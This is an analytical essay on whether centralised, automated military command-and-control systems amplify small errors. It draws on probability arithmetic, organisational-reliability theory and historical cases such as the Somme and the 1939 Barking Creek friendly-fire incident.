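# Does centralised automation of military decision-making amplify small errors?

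## What would it mean for a command system to amplify an error?

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment by which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Armed forces are moving more of it into shared, partly automated software that draws on common databases. The question is whether such systems turn small mistakes, such as a stale database entry, a faulty chip or a rounding error, into large harm more often than slower or more dispersed command does. The answer is not obvious, because shared software copies a wrong grid reference to every headquarters but also reduces the retyping that can introduce such errors.

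In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) prefer the US Defense Department's definition of command and control, which concerns a designated commander's authority to direct assigned forces to accomplish a mission. They also cite the Marine Corps' definition, which is closer to a loop in which a commander recognises what needs to be done and makes sure someone does it. An error can enter at either step, through what the commander believes or what the commander orders.

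### From separate screens to shared software

American operations centres have long depended on what officials call "swivel chair" work. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog agency, describes how analysts read data from several systems on several displays and type them into another system. They do this partly because the data have different formats or levels of secrecy.

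Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued a remedy that it now calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" means across the services, "combined" means with allies, and the domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The concept is for sensors, databases, weapons and commanders to exchange data directly, so that commanders can understand a battle and act on it sooner. Its early slogan was about connecting every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic. Militaries around the world are also trying to shorten the time from sensor to weapon, according to CNA (2026), an American research organisation, and Chinese military analysts follow the US effort closely.

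Much of the American work now runs through one product, Palantir's Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that its users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff accounts. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described to Congress a "single-pane-of-glass" that reaches from the forward operator to the President, and a separate data platform meant as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence.

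The consolidation is still partly a plan. GAO auditors found the services and regional commands building their own data systems with no common framework, and sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments. No one has yet observed a fully unified system throughout a long war, so much of the evidence has to come from older and smaller systems.

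### Machines that recommend and machines that act

Critics worry most about the part of command and control called the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the US Air Force's six steps as find (notice a possible target), fix (establish where it is), track (keep watching it), target (choose a weapon), engage (fire) and assess (look at what happened).

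*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), an article urging a faster chain, gives an example from Baghdad. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, somebody supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a residential neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber turned towards the site, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December. The later steps followed quickly and relied on the first report, whatever the source had seen, and the one step designed to reveal a mistake came after the bombing. For a fixed site such as a depot, the chain may start from older information in a target record, the database entry that lists what the site is, where it is and why forces may strike it.

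Automation means having a machine do part of a decision, whether sensing, sorting, recommending or acting. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, complain that debates about "military AI" run these together. A decision-support system gathers data and recommends actions while a person formally decides. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and now with models that learn from data. An autonomous weapon system can itself select and engage a target. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system does not always carry over to another, and for errors the difference is plain enough. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, nobody else has to agree. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person has to accept it before anything explodes. Maven belongs with the systems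 that support a decision: its user selects the aircraft or other asset and orders the strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

That human step is useful only if the person would notice the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, makes this less likely. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an essay from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, adds that a support tool can narrow the options a commander sees, leaving the commander nominally in charge of choices the machine has already shaped. Under time pressure, a system that only recommends actions may therefore have much the same effect as one that carries them out.

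### What a force can centralise

Centralisation also has several meanings. A force can concentrate information, so that one headquarters sees what every unit sees. It can concentrate authority, so that decisions are left to fewer, more senior people. Or it can concentrate data and software, so that many units depend on the same database and the same code, whoever decides.

A military can centralise its data while dispersing its headquarters or loosening central authority. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme, which GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examines, will feed all its applications from one common data layer. It is also meant to give the Army command posts that are more mobile and better able to survive a large war. Russia's Svod system pools drone feeds, sensor data and battlefield reports into a more unified picture. Project Ploughshares describes Svod's purpose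 as quicker reactions at lower levels, because officers in a highly centralised army had been failing to decide in time.

A shared network can centralise command or decentralise it. If a general and a platoon leader have the same live map, the general can direct the platoon from three hundred miles away, but the platoon leader also knows much of what the general knows and can act without asking. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that networks will turn the commander from a coach into a chess player who moves every piece. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats the two outcomes as ends of a continuum. At one end, a picture that seems to show everything tempts senior officers to micromanage. At the other, software aboard a small unit's own equipment may let that unit observe, decide and act faster than its enemy. Official requirements for CJADC2 also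 combine the two, since the twelve functions that GAO lists include integrating plans with higher headquarters and decentralising execution through orders in the style of mission command, in which a commander states the aim and leaves subordinates to choose the means.

Each kind of centralisation carries its own risk. Concentrated authority means that one person's bad judgement binds many units, and concentrated information means that everyone may end up relying on one analyst's misreading. When data and software are concentrated, many users can inherit the same mistake because they rely on the same source. Delegating authority gives little protection against this kind of shared error, since forty platoon leaders using the same data may each decide freely and still all be wrong about the same bridge.

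### Severity, spread and duration

A command system amplifies an error when a small mistake leads to much more harm than the same mistake would cause under another arrangement of command. For example, a clerk might record that a bridge can carry tanks when it can carry only trucks.

The mistake may grow more severe as later decisions build on it. Planners send an armoured column over the bridge and set the artillery and fuel convoys to the column's timetable, so the whole attack depends on the clerk's entry by the time the first tank reaches the river. This is more likely under tight coupling, a design in which one step triggers the next with little time to intervene.

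The error may instead spread if the entry goes into a common database and every division plans with it, including some whose own engineers would otherwise have measured the bridge.

An error may also last. Suppose the column takes another route and nobody tests the bridge. The entry then stays in the record for two years, looking more trustworthy as it ages. How long an error lasts depends on feedback delay, the time between an action and the arrival of information about its effect, and on whether the people who learn the truth can change the record. The three forms compound, since an error that lasts has more time to spread and to get into more plans.

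None of this shows that centralised automation is worse. Dispersed units with paper maps make mistakes about bridges too, and a disaster in a networked force does not show what would have happened without the network. Every claim of amplification needs a comparison with another arrangement that the force could really have used, with the same initial mistake and the same mission.

A little arithmetic shows why. Take ten units. In one arrangement each keeps its own map, and each map has an independent 5% chance of showing the bridge wrongly. In the other, all ten use a single, better-kept map with a 1% chance of being wrong. With separate maps, the average number of misled units is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. With the shared map it is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, a fivefold improvement. But whenever the shared map is wrong, it misleads all ten units together. The chance that ten separate maps all fail is 0.05¹⁰,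 or about one in ten trillion. (Real maps often descend from one survey, so true independence is rarer than this assumes.)

The figures are invented, but they show the difference between how often errors enter and how far each one spreads, which arguments about command often confuse. The shared map amplifies every mistake tenfold but still misleads fewer units on average. The force should share the map if ten misled units are only ten times as bad as one, but it may prefer separate maps if misleading ten at once would lose the campaign. The averages also leave out an advantage of separate maps, which is that when two of them disagree, somebody knows that something is wrong. This is an independent check, meaning a review that draws on evidence other than the evidence under review. Two officers who read the same database entry one after the other do not provide an independent check, because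 they both rely on that entry.

### Friction

The Prussian officer Clausewitz gave the classic statement of the problem in *On War* (1832): "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares the commander to a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a journey before night. The traveller finds no horses at the post station, or only bad ones, then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to arrive at all. Each mishap is minor, but they accumulate, and the army falls short of its plan. Clausewitz called this friction. In the next chapter, reproduced on the website Clausewitz Studies, he grouped it with danger, exertion and the problem of information as a "general friction" that hinders every activity in war.

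Friction, as Clausewitz described it, is mostly many mishaps that together produce less than the commander intended, whereas amplification is a single mishap producing more than anyone intended. Friction may even counteract amplification. A courier who gets lost for three hours delays a bad order as much as a good one, and somebody might discover the mistake in that time. CJADC2 is in large part an attempt to remove friction, some of which may have been useful.

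### The case for centralised automation, and the case against

Supporters have a good argument that integration reduces errors as well as delays, because separate systems hide contradictions. US Central Command officials told GAO that planners used to collect operational and logistical information separately, then combine it in documents and slide decks to judge whether a plan was feasible. After the Pentagon joined the two data systems, a planner could see at once where supplies might fall short and change the plan before anyone acted on it. Swivel-chair work, in which staff move data between systems by hand, is also a likely source of copying mistakes, though GAO criticises it for being slow and inefficient, and the error rate would need measuring. Stanley also cites fatigue as a source of error, since analysts commonly spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies before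 automation.

Speed can prevent mistakes. If a headquarters takes all morning to pass on a vehicle's position, the vehicle may have moved by the time the report arrives, making the position wrong even if everyone copied it correctly. Stanley told Congress that the new systems had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours.

Critics worry about the same speed because it increases the number of targets processed. Officials of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and that advanced AI tools might raise this to 5,000. If the share of faulty target records stayed the same, about ninety times as many would enter the process each day, and the same number of reviewers could give each record about a ninetieth of the attention. Supporters can reply that better tools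 would lower the share of faulty records, but it would have to fall to about a ninetieth of its current level to keep their daily number from rising.

Common systems also give an enemy a reason to introduce errors deliberately, because one false report planted in a shared picture can mislead many units at once. Project Ploughshares warns that highly networked command is open to spoofing and data manipulation. Officials in several organisations told GAO that they feared being locked in to a single vendor, which would make a flawed product expensive to replace.

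*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites a French Army observation that some "centralising digital tools" can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative. Those subordinates are often the only people close enough to see a problem, such as a bridge that will not hold.

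## How can a small error grow inside a command system?

A shared map reduces the average number of units with wrong information only if it is more accurate than the separate maps it replaces. Suppose 100 units need to know where a friendly battalion is, and each has an independent record with a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit will be wrong. If all 100 units instead copy a single record with the same 1% chance of error, they will all be wrong 1% of the time and all be right otherwise, so the average is still 1.

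| | 100 separate records | One shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong units | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no unit is wrong | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more are wrong | 0.34% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Centralising the record does not change the average number of wrong units, but it makes the worst case larger. This increases the average harm if harm grows faster than the number of wrong units, as it may when units have to cover for one another. If harm grows with the square of that number, the average harm is about 2 with separate records and 100 with the shared one. The shared record would need an error rate of about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the original, to do no more harm on average than separate records.

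A shared record can also be the safer choice. On a tense border, one battery firing at the wrong target may start a war, and ninety-nine more doing the same would add little harm. At least one battery is wrong 63% of the time with separate records, compared with 1% of the time with a shared one, so a force in that position should prefer one good shared record.

Most forces fall between the two columns, since their units share some sources and not others. If each of n units has a chance p of error, and the errors of any two units have correlation ρ, the variance in the number of wrong units is np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]. With 100 units and a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is almost six times what it would be with independent errors. A shared survey or satellite clock, or several language models trained on similar text, could produce a correlation of that size.

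### Three signatures on one record

Armed forces rely on review to stop errors before they do harm. If three officers must review and sign each decision, and each catches 80% of errors independently, 0.8% of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. If the officers all rely on the same record and so miss the same errors, 20% get through, twenty-five times as many.

Real reviews usually involve both errors that can be caught from the record and errors that cannot. Suppose one error in ten is undetectable to anyone who has only the record, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest. Three reviewers then miss 10.7% of all errors, and a fourth reduces that to 10.1%, which is hardly worth the officer's time. The force would do better to send a drone to look at the site or ask a source that did not supply the record.

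Engineers call a failure that defeats several safeguards at once a common-mode or common-cause failure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its boosters, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. In the fatal launch of 1986, the failure of the first ring led the second to fail. The backup had also helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather would be safe. Similarly, a commander who sees three signatures on a target may approve a strike that would have seemed doubtful with only one.

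### The economists' case for a second approval

Reviewers can reject good proposals as well as approve bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) built a theory of organisations on both kinds of mistake. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several units can approve it alone. They wrote about firms and whole economies, but the same arithmetic applies to proposed strikes, and it is the main theoretical argument against the view that centralisation makes errors worse.

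Suppose each reviewer passes 10% of bad proposals and 90% of good ones, and that reviewers err independently. Requiring two approvals passes 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the bad proposals and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the good ones. If either reviewer can approve alone, a proposal fails only when both reject it, so 19% of the bad and 99% of the good get through. Here is what happens to 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 100 are mistaken:

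| Rule | Mistaken strikes carried out | Sound strikes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10 | 90 |
| Both of two must approve | 1 | 171 |
| Either of two may approve | 19 | 9 |
| Two of three must approve | about 3 | about 25 |

Central approval can therefore reduce wrongful strikes and increase missed ones. Requiring both approvals instead of either one prevents 18 mistaken strikes and loses 162 sound ones, so it is worth doing if a mistaken strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. If half of the proposals were mistaken, the two numbers would be equal, and a second approval would be worth requiring if a mistaken strike were at all worse than a missed target. A second approval is more useful when more of the proposals are mistaken, which is a reason to add one when an unproven system starts generating targets. A missed target can also be a small error with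 a large result, for instance when a rejected strike would have destroyed a launcher that fires on a town the next morning.

The arrangement in the last row of the table does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it requires more reviewing. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, worked out the best size for each form of organisation, and the best level of consensus for a committee, when evaluation is costly. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, found that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually an inferior design, so considering only central or local approval usually leaves out better options.

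All of these benefits depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If two reviewers rely on the same record and always err together, the pair passes 10% of the bad proposals and 90% of the good ones, the same as one reviewer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair passes 5.5% of the bad proposals, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. In a force that centralises its data along with its approvals, requiring a second approval may slow decisions and add little protection.

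The two economists also reached a result similar to the one about shared records. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) examines how managers appoint other managers over time, and finds that quality varies more in a centralised system. A very able person at the top improves many appointments at once, and a poor one presumably worsens as many.

### Normal accidents

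In these calculations an error either passes a check or fails it, and stays the same size. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how small failures combine. He recounts in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, that four things went wrong at the plant. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed.

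Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system, complex interaction and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts sit close together, share components and feed back on one another, and operators learn the system's state only indirectly, so two failures can combine in a way nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time to stop the results from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow held that occasional serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both properties. He called them "normal" for that reason, though he expected them to be rare.

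In his chart of industries, Perrow classed military early warning as complex and tightly coupled, and "military adventures", like universities, as complex but loosely coupled. That seems right for most of military history, when there was plenty of time to query a garbled order. The worry is that automated command makes ordinary operations more tightly coupled, like early warning. Vuletić (2026) argues along these lines in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*. He imagines software that combines intelligence reports and labels some ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. The label appears on dashboards at every level of command, and officers begin to act on it before anyone has explored another reading of the data. Vuletić derives this proposition from theory and offers no data to test it.

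Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should make decisions. Tight coupling calls for central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation can see the whole. But when small faults combine in strange ways, only the people close to the equipment can make sense of them, so complex interaction calls for local decisions. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to do both. He found that risky systems tended to err towards centralisation because designers and managers prefer it, though he granted that an immediate central response to a failure has advantages.

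Perrow's military example is a friendly fire accident in 1994, when two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying officials of an international mission over northern Iraq (Perrow's entry misplaces the event in Iran in 1991). The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighter pilots had challenged them by radio and flown past for a look. Scott Snook, who wrote a book on the accident, traced it to many small mistakes and mismatches between organisations, none of them enough to cause it alone. Perrow thinks the hundreds of corrective steps that followed were largely irrelevant, because more than 1,000 sorties had gone without such an accident. I think that inference is too quick, since a fault that causes a fatal accident once in a thousand sorties is well worth removing.

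Perrow's chart has predicted accidents poorly. Leveson and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons and airliners are in its most dangerous quarter, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Many oil refineries have bad safety records, although they count as manufacturing, which Perrow placed in the safest quarter. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular. Leveson and colleagues still accept that complexity and coupling raise risk, but they want analysts to measure both in a particular design. Two command networks with the same purpose can therefore carry very different risks.

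### Aircraft carriers

Researchers at Berkeley challenged Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to do what his theory ruled out. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where a young crew with constant turnover launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs.

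Aircraft carrier landings show how crews can catch small errors before they cause accidents. A carrier stops an incoming jet with cables attached to engines below deck, and the crew must set four of these engines for the jet's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear out the tailhook, and too light a setting can let the jet roll off the deck into the sea. Four separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen for anything out of place. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years.

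The four teams could still make a shared mistake, because they all took their instructions from the tower. Rochlin and colleagues observed that a collective mistake could arise only there, and that the Navy had added further independent checks at that point. The crew knew of this risk and watched the tower closely.

Authority on the flight deck was also more dispersed than the Navy's ranks suggest. Even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and faced no penalty for being wrong. Combining a strict hierarchy with a veto for everyone partly answers Perrow's dilemma. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, lists this kind of local authority among the school's prescriptions, along with multiple independent channels, continuous training and learning from near-misses.

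Crews on the carriers were wary of automation. Operators read advanced radars and wrote the results in grease pencil. The Navy tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson. Somebody would have had to enter almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations into it, which Rochlin and colleagues judged nearly impossible because probably no one person in the Navy had such knowledge. Designers of a single database for a whole force face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

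It is doubtful that the carrier's success would fully carry over to war. Leveson and colleagues note that the researchers watched peacetime operations, in which a carrier could delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather, so the system had more slack than it appeared to have. They also note that the sailor's veto can only move the system towards a safe state. At a busy airport, by contrast, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. Roberts, one of the school's founders, later cautioned in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the teams had studied subunits, which may not represent whole organisations. In military command, the veto should work well against a planned strike on a depot, which can usually wait a day. It is much less useful to an air-defence crew with a missile coming towards a city, because holding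 fire is dangerous too.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. In formerly classified archives he found a series of close calls, although the absence of any accidental detonation or accidental war had seemed to strongly support the high-reliability school. According to that school, strict discipline and backup systems should have kept such incidents rare, and the organisations should have learned from them. Perrow's theory implied that safeguards would sometimes contribute to the incidents.

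Sagan mostly agreed with Perrow. He summarised his reasons in *Limits of safety*: adding safety devices to complex organisations often creates hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling makes one failure cause others, and members' parochial interests limit what an organisation learns from accidents. Sagan added the last reason to the theory himself. An officer whose career or service would suffer from an honest report has a motive to describe a near-disaster as proof that the safeguards worked.

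Leveson and colleagues object that the same close calls could show either how lucky the country was or how well its defences held. That is a fair objection to counting incidents, but it is less persuasive about learning, because high-reliability researchers considered learning one mark of a safe organisation and Sagan often found it missing. Investigators can also reduce the ambiguity by asking what stopped each incident. A planned check that relied on separate evidence supports the high-reliability school, while a lucky guess by someone who happened to be on duty supports Perrow.

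### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues think both schools wrongly assume that accidents start with something breaking. They cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they normally would. The software treated the signal as evidence that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Every part had worked as designed, so a second copy of the software would have shut off the engines too.

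Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. A system must meet certain constraints, such as pilots being able to tell friend from foe. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts to enforce those constraints. To do this, it needs a model of the thing it controls, kept up to date by feedback. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the world but the controller still relies on it.

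In targeting, the target record is part of that model. Suppose an army turns a barracks into a clinic, but the record still lists a barracks. Even if the software retrieves the right entry, the planner picks a suitable weapon and the bomb lands exactly where the pilot aimed it, the strike hits a clinic. Greater accuracy at any of these steps would not prevent this. The force needs a way to update the record when a building's use changes, and the longer the feedback delay, the more strikes it may plan from the old entry.

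Dispersing decisions does not remove the problem, because controllers can have conflicting models. For example, two headquarters may each believe the other has checked the site. Leveson and colleagues argue that local decisions are safe only if the people making them have information about the whole system, or if designers have separated its parts so that a decision in one cannot harm the others. On this view, a common picture can make decentralised command safer, even though it can also spread an error to everyone who uses it.

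### What would count against each theory

Suppose a force merges its target databases, adds software to rank targets, and requires a second headquarters to approve each strike. Under Sah and Stiglitz's model, the second approval should lead to fewer wrongful strikes but more missed targets. If it slowed the force down and wrongful strikes stayed as common as before, the two headquarters would probably be making the same mistakes, and the case for central approval would fail for that force.

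Perrow would expect the merged system to have rare but serious accidents that begin with several minor faults, and some of the added safeguards to contribute to them. In his terms, a single wrong entry that everyone copies is a different kind of accident, a preventable component failure. Years of fast, closely linked operations in which small faults stayed local would be evidence against his theory, provided that investigators had looked for near-misses as carefully as Sagan did. The absence of disasters alone would prove little. After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. Perrow explains that the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind or a crowded neighbourhood, had been absent.

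High-reliability researchers would expect units with long training, separate sources and a real right to stop a strike to make far fewer serious errors than other units using the same software. Finding no difference, or one that disappears once war leads units to put speed ahead of caution, would count heavily against their view.

Leveson's account is harder to refute, since almost any accident can be described afterwards as a failure of control. But it does make one claim that a force could test, which is that better feedback from the site to the record should prevent more wrongful strikes than another reviewer or a spare server would. If most accidents came from random breakdowns, the spare server would prevent more.

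## What does the history of centralised command show, from the Somme to Vietnam?

The military historian Martin van Creveld made the best-known historical case against central control in *Command in War* (1985). *Tyranny of the Immediate* (2020), by the Canadian officer McMullen, summarises his view that command has always been a struggle with uncertainty, and that a headquarters can cope in two ways. It can gather more information, which tends to move decisions up to whoever receives it. Or it can leave decisions to the units in contact with the enemy and accept knowing less about what they are doing.

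Van Creveld's examples include the Prussian army of 1866 and the British army on the Somme in 1916, which took opposite approaches to centralised command. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, beat Austria while sending army commanders brief directives and leaving much of the rest to them. British generals on the Somme planned an attack in detail and tried to run it from behind the lines.

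### The first morning on the Somme

British infantry left their trenches at 7:30 a.m. on July 1, 1916, after a week of shelling that was supposed to have destroyed the German positions. Perdue, in *‘Lions Led by Donkeys’*, blames the disaster on a command philosophy built around that assumption. The attack followed a timetable, commanders suppressed intelligence that contradicted the plan, and junior leaders had little room for initiative. War on the Rocks' *Slaughter on the Somme* (2016) puts casualties at 60,000 in twenty-four hours, the most in any day of British military history. Some battalions lost 90% of their men in an hour.

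News also took about an hour to arrive. *Command or Control* (Bungay, 2015) describes the morning at X Corps, whose commander, Thomas Morland, was watching from a village five kilometres west of the fighting. At about 8:30 Morland learned that one brigade of the 36th (Ulster) Division had taken a German strongpoint, the Schwaben Redoubt, and that all the other attacking brigades were in difficulty. Two minutes later the division asked whether its reserve brigade should advance to the second German line as planned. Morland decided to wait for more information.

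A timetable makes that sort of delay dangerous. If a new wave sets off every ten minutes and news takes an hour, five more waves have gone before the general hears what happened to the first. Waiting for a better report adds to the delay. McMullen cites two historians who noticed the same habit among commanders in the 1991 Gulf War and called it the "Schwarzkopf syndrome", a reluctance to act on imperfect knowledge when the next report might be perfect. Still, Morland may have been right to hesitate, because the attack was failing on both sides of the redoubt and a fresh brigade would have been advancing into a pocket. The Ulster division lost 5,000 men in two days as it was.

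The Somme is a doubtful example of a small error, because the whole plan rested on the belief that the bombardment had destroyed the German defences. Even under very loose command, the infantry would still have met machine guns that the shells had missed. Rigid control probably increased the casualties by sending later waves after the first had failed, but nobody can say by how much.

The comparison with Moltke also has problems. McMullen, who mostly agrees with van Creveld, notes that the Prussians delegated largely because they had no technical means of directing dispersed forces during a battle. Moltke also fought a short war of movement, without trenches or machine guns. His own army later struggled on the Somme, where the scale of the fighting forced it to develop new methods of command, according to Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of the Somme and German Battle Management* (2016). The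 British army's worst day is also an unfair sample of its command system, because most historians of the war now accept that the army learned from its battles, though they disagree about how.

Van Creveld can reply that the German army of 1916 was not much more mobile than the British, yet later theorists of flexible warfare took its tactics as their model. Equipment cannot explain the difference between the two armies' tactics, but habits of command may explain some of it.

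### Barking Creek

Britain's air defences in 1939 provide a much clearer example of a small error growing. Coastal radar stations, volunteer Observer Corps posts and anti-aircraft batteries all telephoned reports to Fighter Command's group and sector commanders, who sent up fighters. People call this network the Dowding system, after Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command.

Black (2020), in *The Battle of Barking Creek*, reconstructs Fighter Command's first disaster from squadron records. At about 6:15 a.m. on September 6, 1939, the fourth day of the war, a searchlight battery on Mersea Island in Essex heard an aircraft overhead in thick fog. The battery reported it to 11 Group headquarters, which ordered fighters to investigate. Twelve Hurricanes of 151 Squadron took off from North Weald at 6:30.

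This was a sensible response to an unknown aircraft, but an electronic block had failed at the radar station at Canewdon, near Southend. The station's signals went out in every direction, and the block was supposed to suppress echoes from behind the station, where British fighters would be. Without it, the Hurricanes, which were inland to the west, appeared on Canewdon's screens as enemy aircraft coming in from the east.

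Controllers sent up more fighters to meet the supposed raiders, and these fighters appeared as more raiders. Fourteen Hurricanes of 56 Squadron took off at 6:40 and twelve Spitfires of 74 Squadron at 6:45. In the end 116 aircraft went up and another 24 were made ready on the ground.

A simple model shows why the fault was much worse than an ordinary false alarm. Let R be the average number of new false raids caused by the fighters sent to meet each false raid. If R is less than 1, the alarm dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) raids, so an R of 0.5 gives an average of two raids in all. If R is greater than 1, each round tends to be bigger than the last until the fighters run out or somebody stops the process. If the block had been working, Canewdon would not have picked up the fighters behind it, and R would have been close to zero.

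Two other false alarms that week did not escalate. On September 3 a French aircraft that had filed no flight plan set off London's sirens, and fighters from Biggin Hill took off and returned. Early the next day a section of 74 Squadron took off to intercept a raid that turned out to be friendly aircraft.

On September 6 the pilots went up expecting to meet Germans. Adolf Malan, leading a flight of 74 Squadron's Spitfires, saw a formation over Essex and ordered an attack. Two of his pilots, Paddy Byrne and John Freeborn, dived on two aircraft flying apart from the rest, which they took for Messerschmitt escorts but which were 56 Squadron's two reserve Hurricanes. Freeborn killed Montagu Hulton-Harrop, the first RAF fighter pilot to die in the war, and Byrne damaged the aircraft of Frank Rose, who crash-landed safely. Rose was flying a reserve aircraft only because an engine would not start.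 On the way home Freeborn tried to attack another aircraft, until a fellow pilot flew in front of him to stop him.

### Who was to blame?

Much of this story is disputed, including the identity of the aircraft over Mersea. Some pilots heard that it was a British Blenheim or Anson, while Dowding said in 1954 that it was a Dutch civilian aircraft. In the usual version, 11 Group asked for six fighters and the sector commander at North Weald sent a whole squadron by mistake. But according to the squadron records, 151 Squadron was already in the air and other bases were launching aircraft too, which is evidence against that version.

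Historians also differ on how far to blame the radar. Black traces the mass launch to the radar station at Canewdon. RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1939* adds "a series of mistakes" in the fighter control system. It also says 72 Squadron opened fire, although Malan and Freeborn belonged to 74. Whether the control system was also at fault matters because a controller who rang North Weald and asked where its Hurricanes were might have broken the loop even with the radar still faulty.

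The most bitter argument was over whether Malan had called off the attack by radio, as he claimed. No other pilot in the squadron heard the order, and Freeborn's barrister called Malan a liar at the court martial, which acquitted both Freeborn and Byrne. Black suggests that Malan may have given the order without being heard. Section leaders' aircraft usually carried a device called pipsqueak, which took over the radio for fourteen seconds in every minute to send a signal that ground stations used to locate friendly fighters. Nobody would have heard Malan if he spoke during those seconds. This is plausible, but an order given at a random moment would have only a 14/60, or 23%, chance of being blocked, and Black does not establish that Malan's aircraft had the device.

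If Black is right, equipment for tracking friendly fighters contributed to the death of one of their pilots, much as one would expect from Perrow's theory of accidents. But the radar fault was also a maintenance failure. It should have been repaired earlier in 1939, and nobody found it until a week after the shooting.

### The same system in 1940

Fighter Command kept central control. It responded by reviewing its whole plotting system, according to the RAF Museum. On September 20 the first women plotters went on watch in its filter rooms, where staff compared reports from different radar stations to work out a single track before passing it on. Over the following months the RAF trained its pilots and ground staff to identify aircraft better, and made technical improvements. It was also fitting fighters with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which marks a friendly aircraft's echo on a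 radar screen. IFF was badly behind schedule and still not fully in use when the Battle of Britain began in the summer of 1940, but by then the radar operators had become better at telling friend from foe.

That summer the system guided fighters to real German raids day after day, and the Luftwaffe failed to win control of the air over southern England. This is good evidence that centralisation does not by itself make small errors grow. The RAF still relied on a shared central picture, but it had lowered R in the model by making that picture more accurate and adopting better ways to recognise its own aircraft.

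For an outnumbered force, knowing where to send its fighters was worth an occasional false scramble. Under a looser arrangement, squadrons could have flown standing patrols and attacked whatever they saw. With no radar plots to mislead them, they would have avoided the loop at Barking Creek, but they would also have missed many raids and worn out pilots and engines patrolling empty sky.

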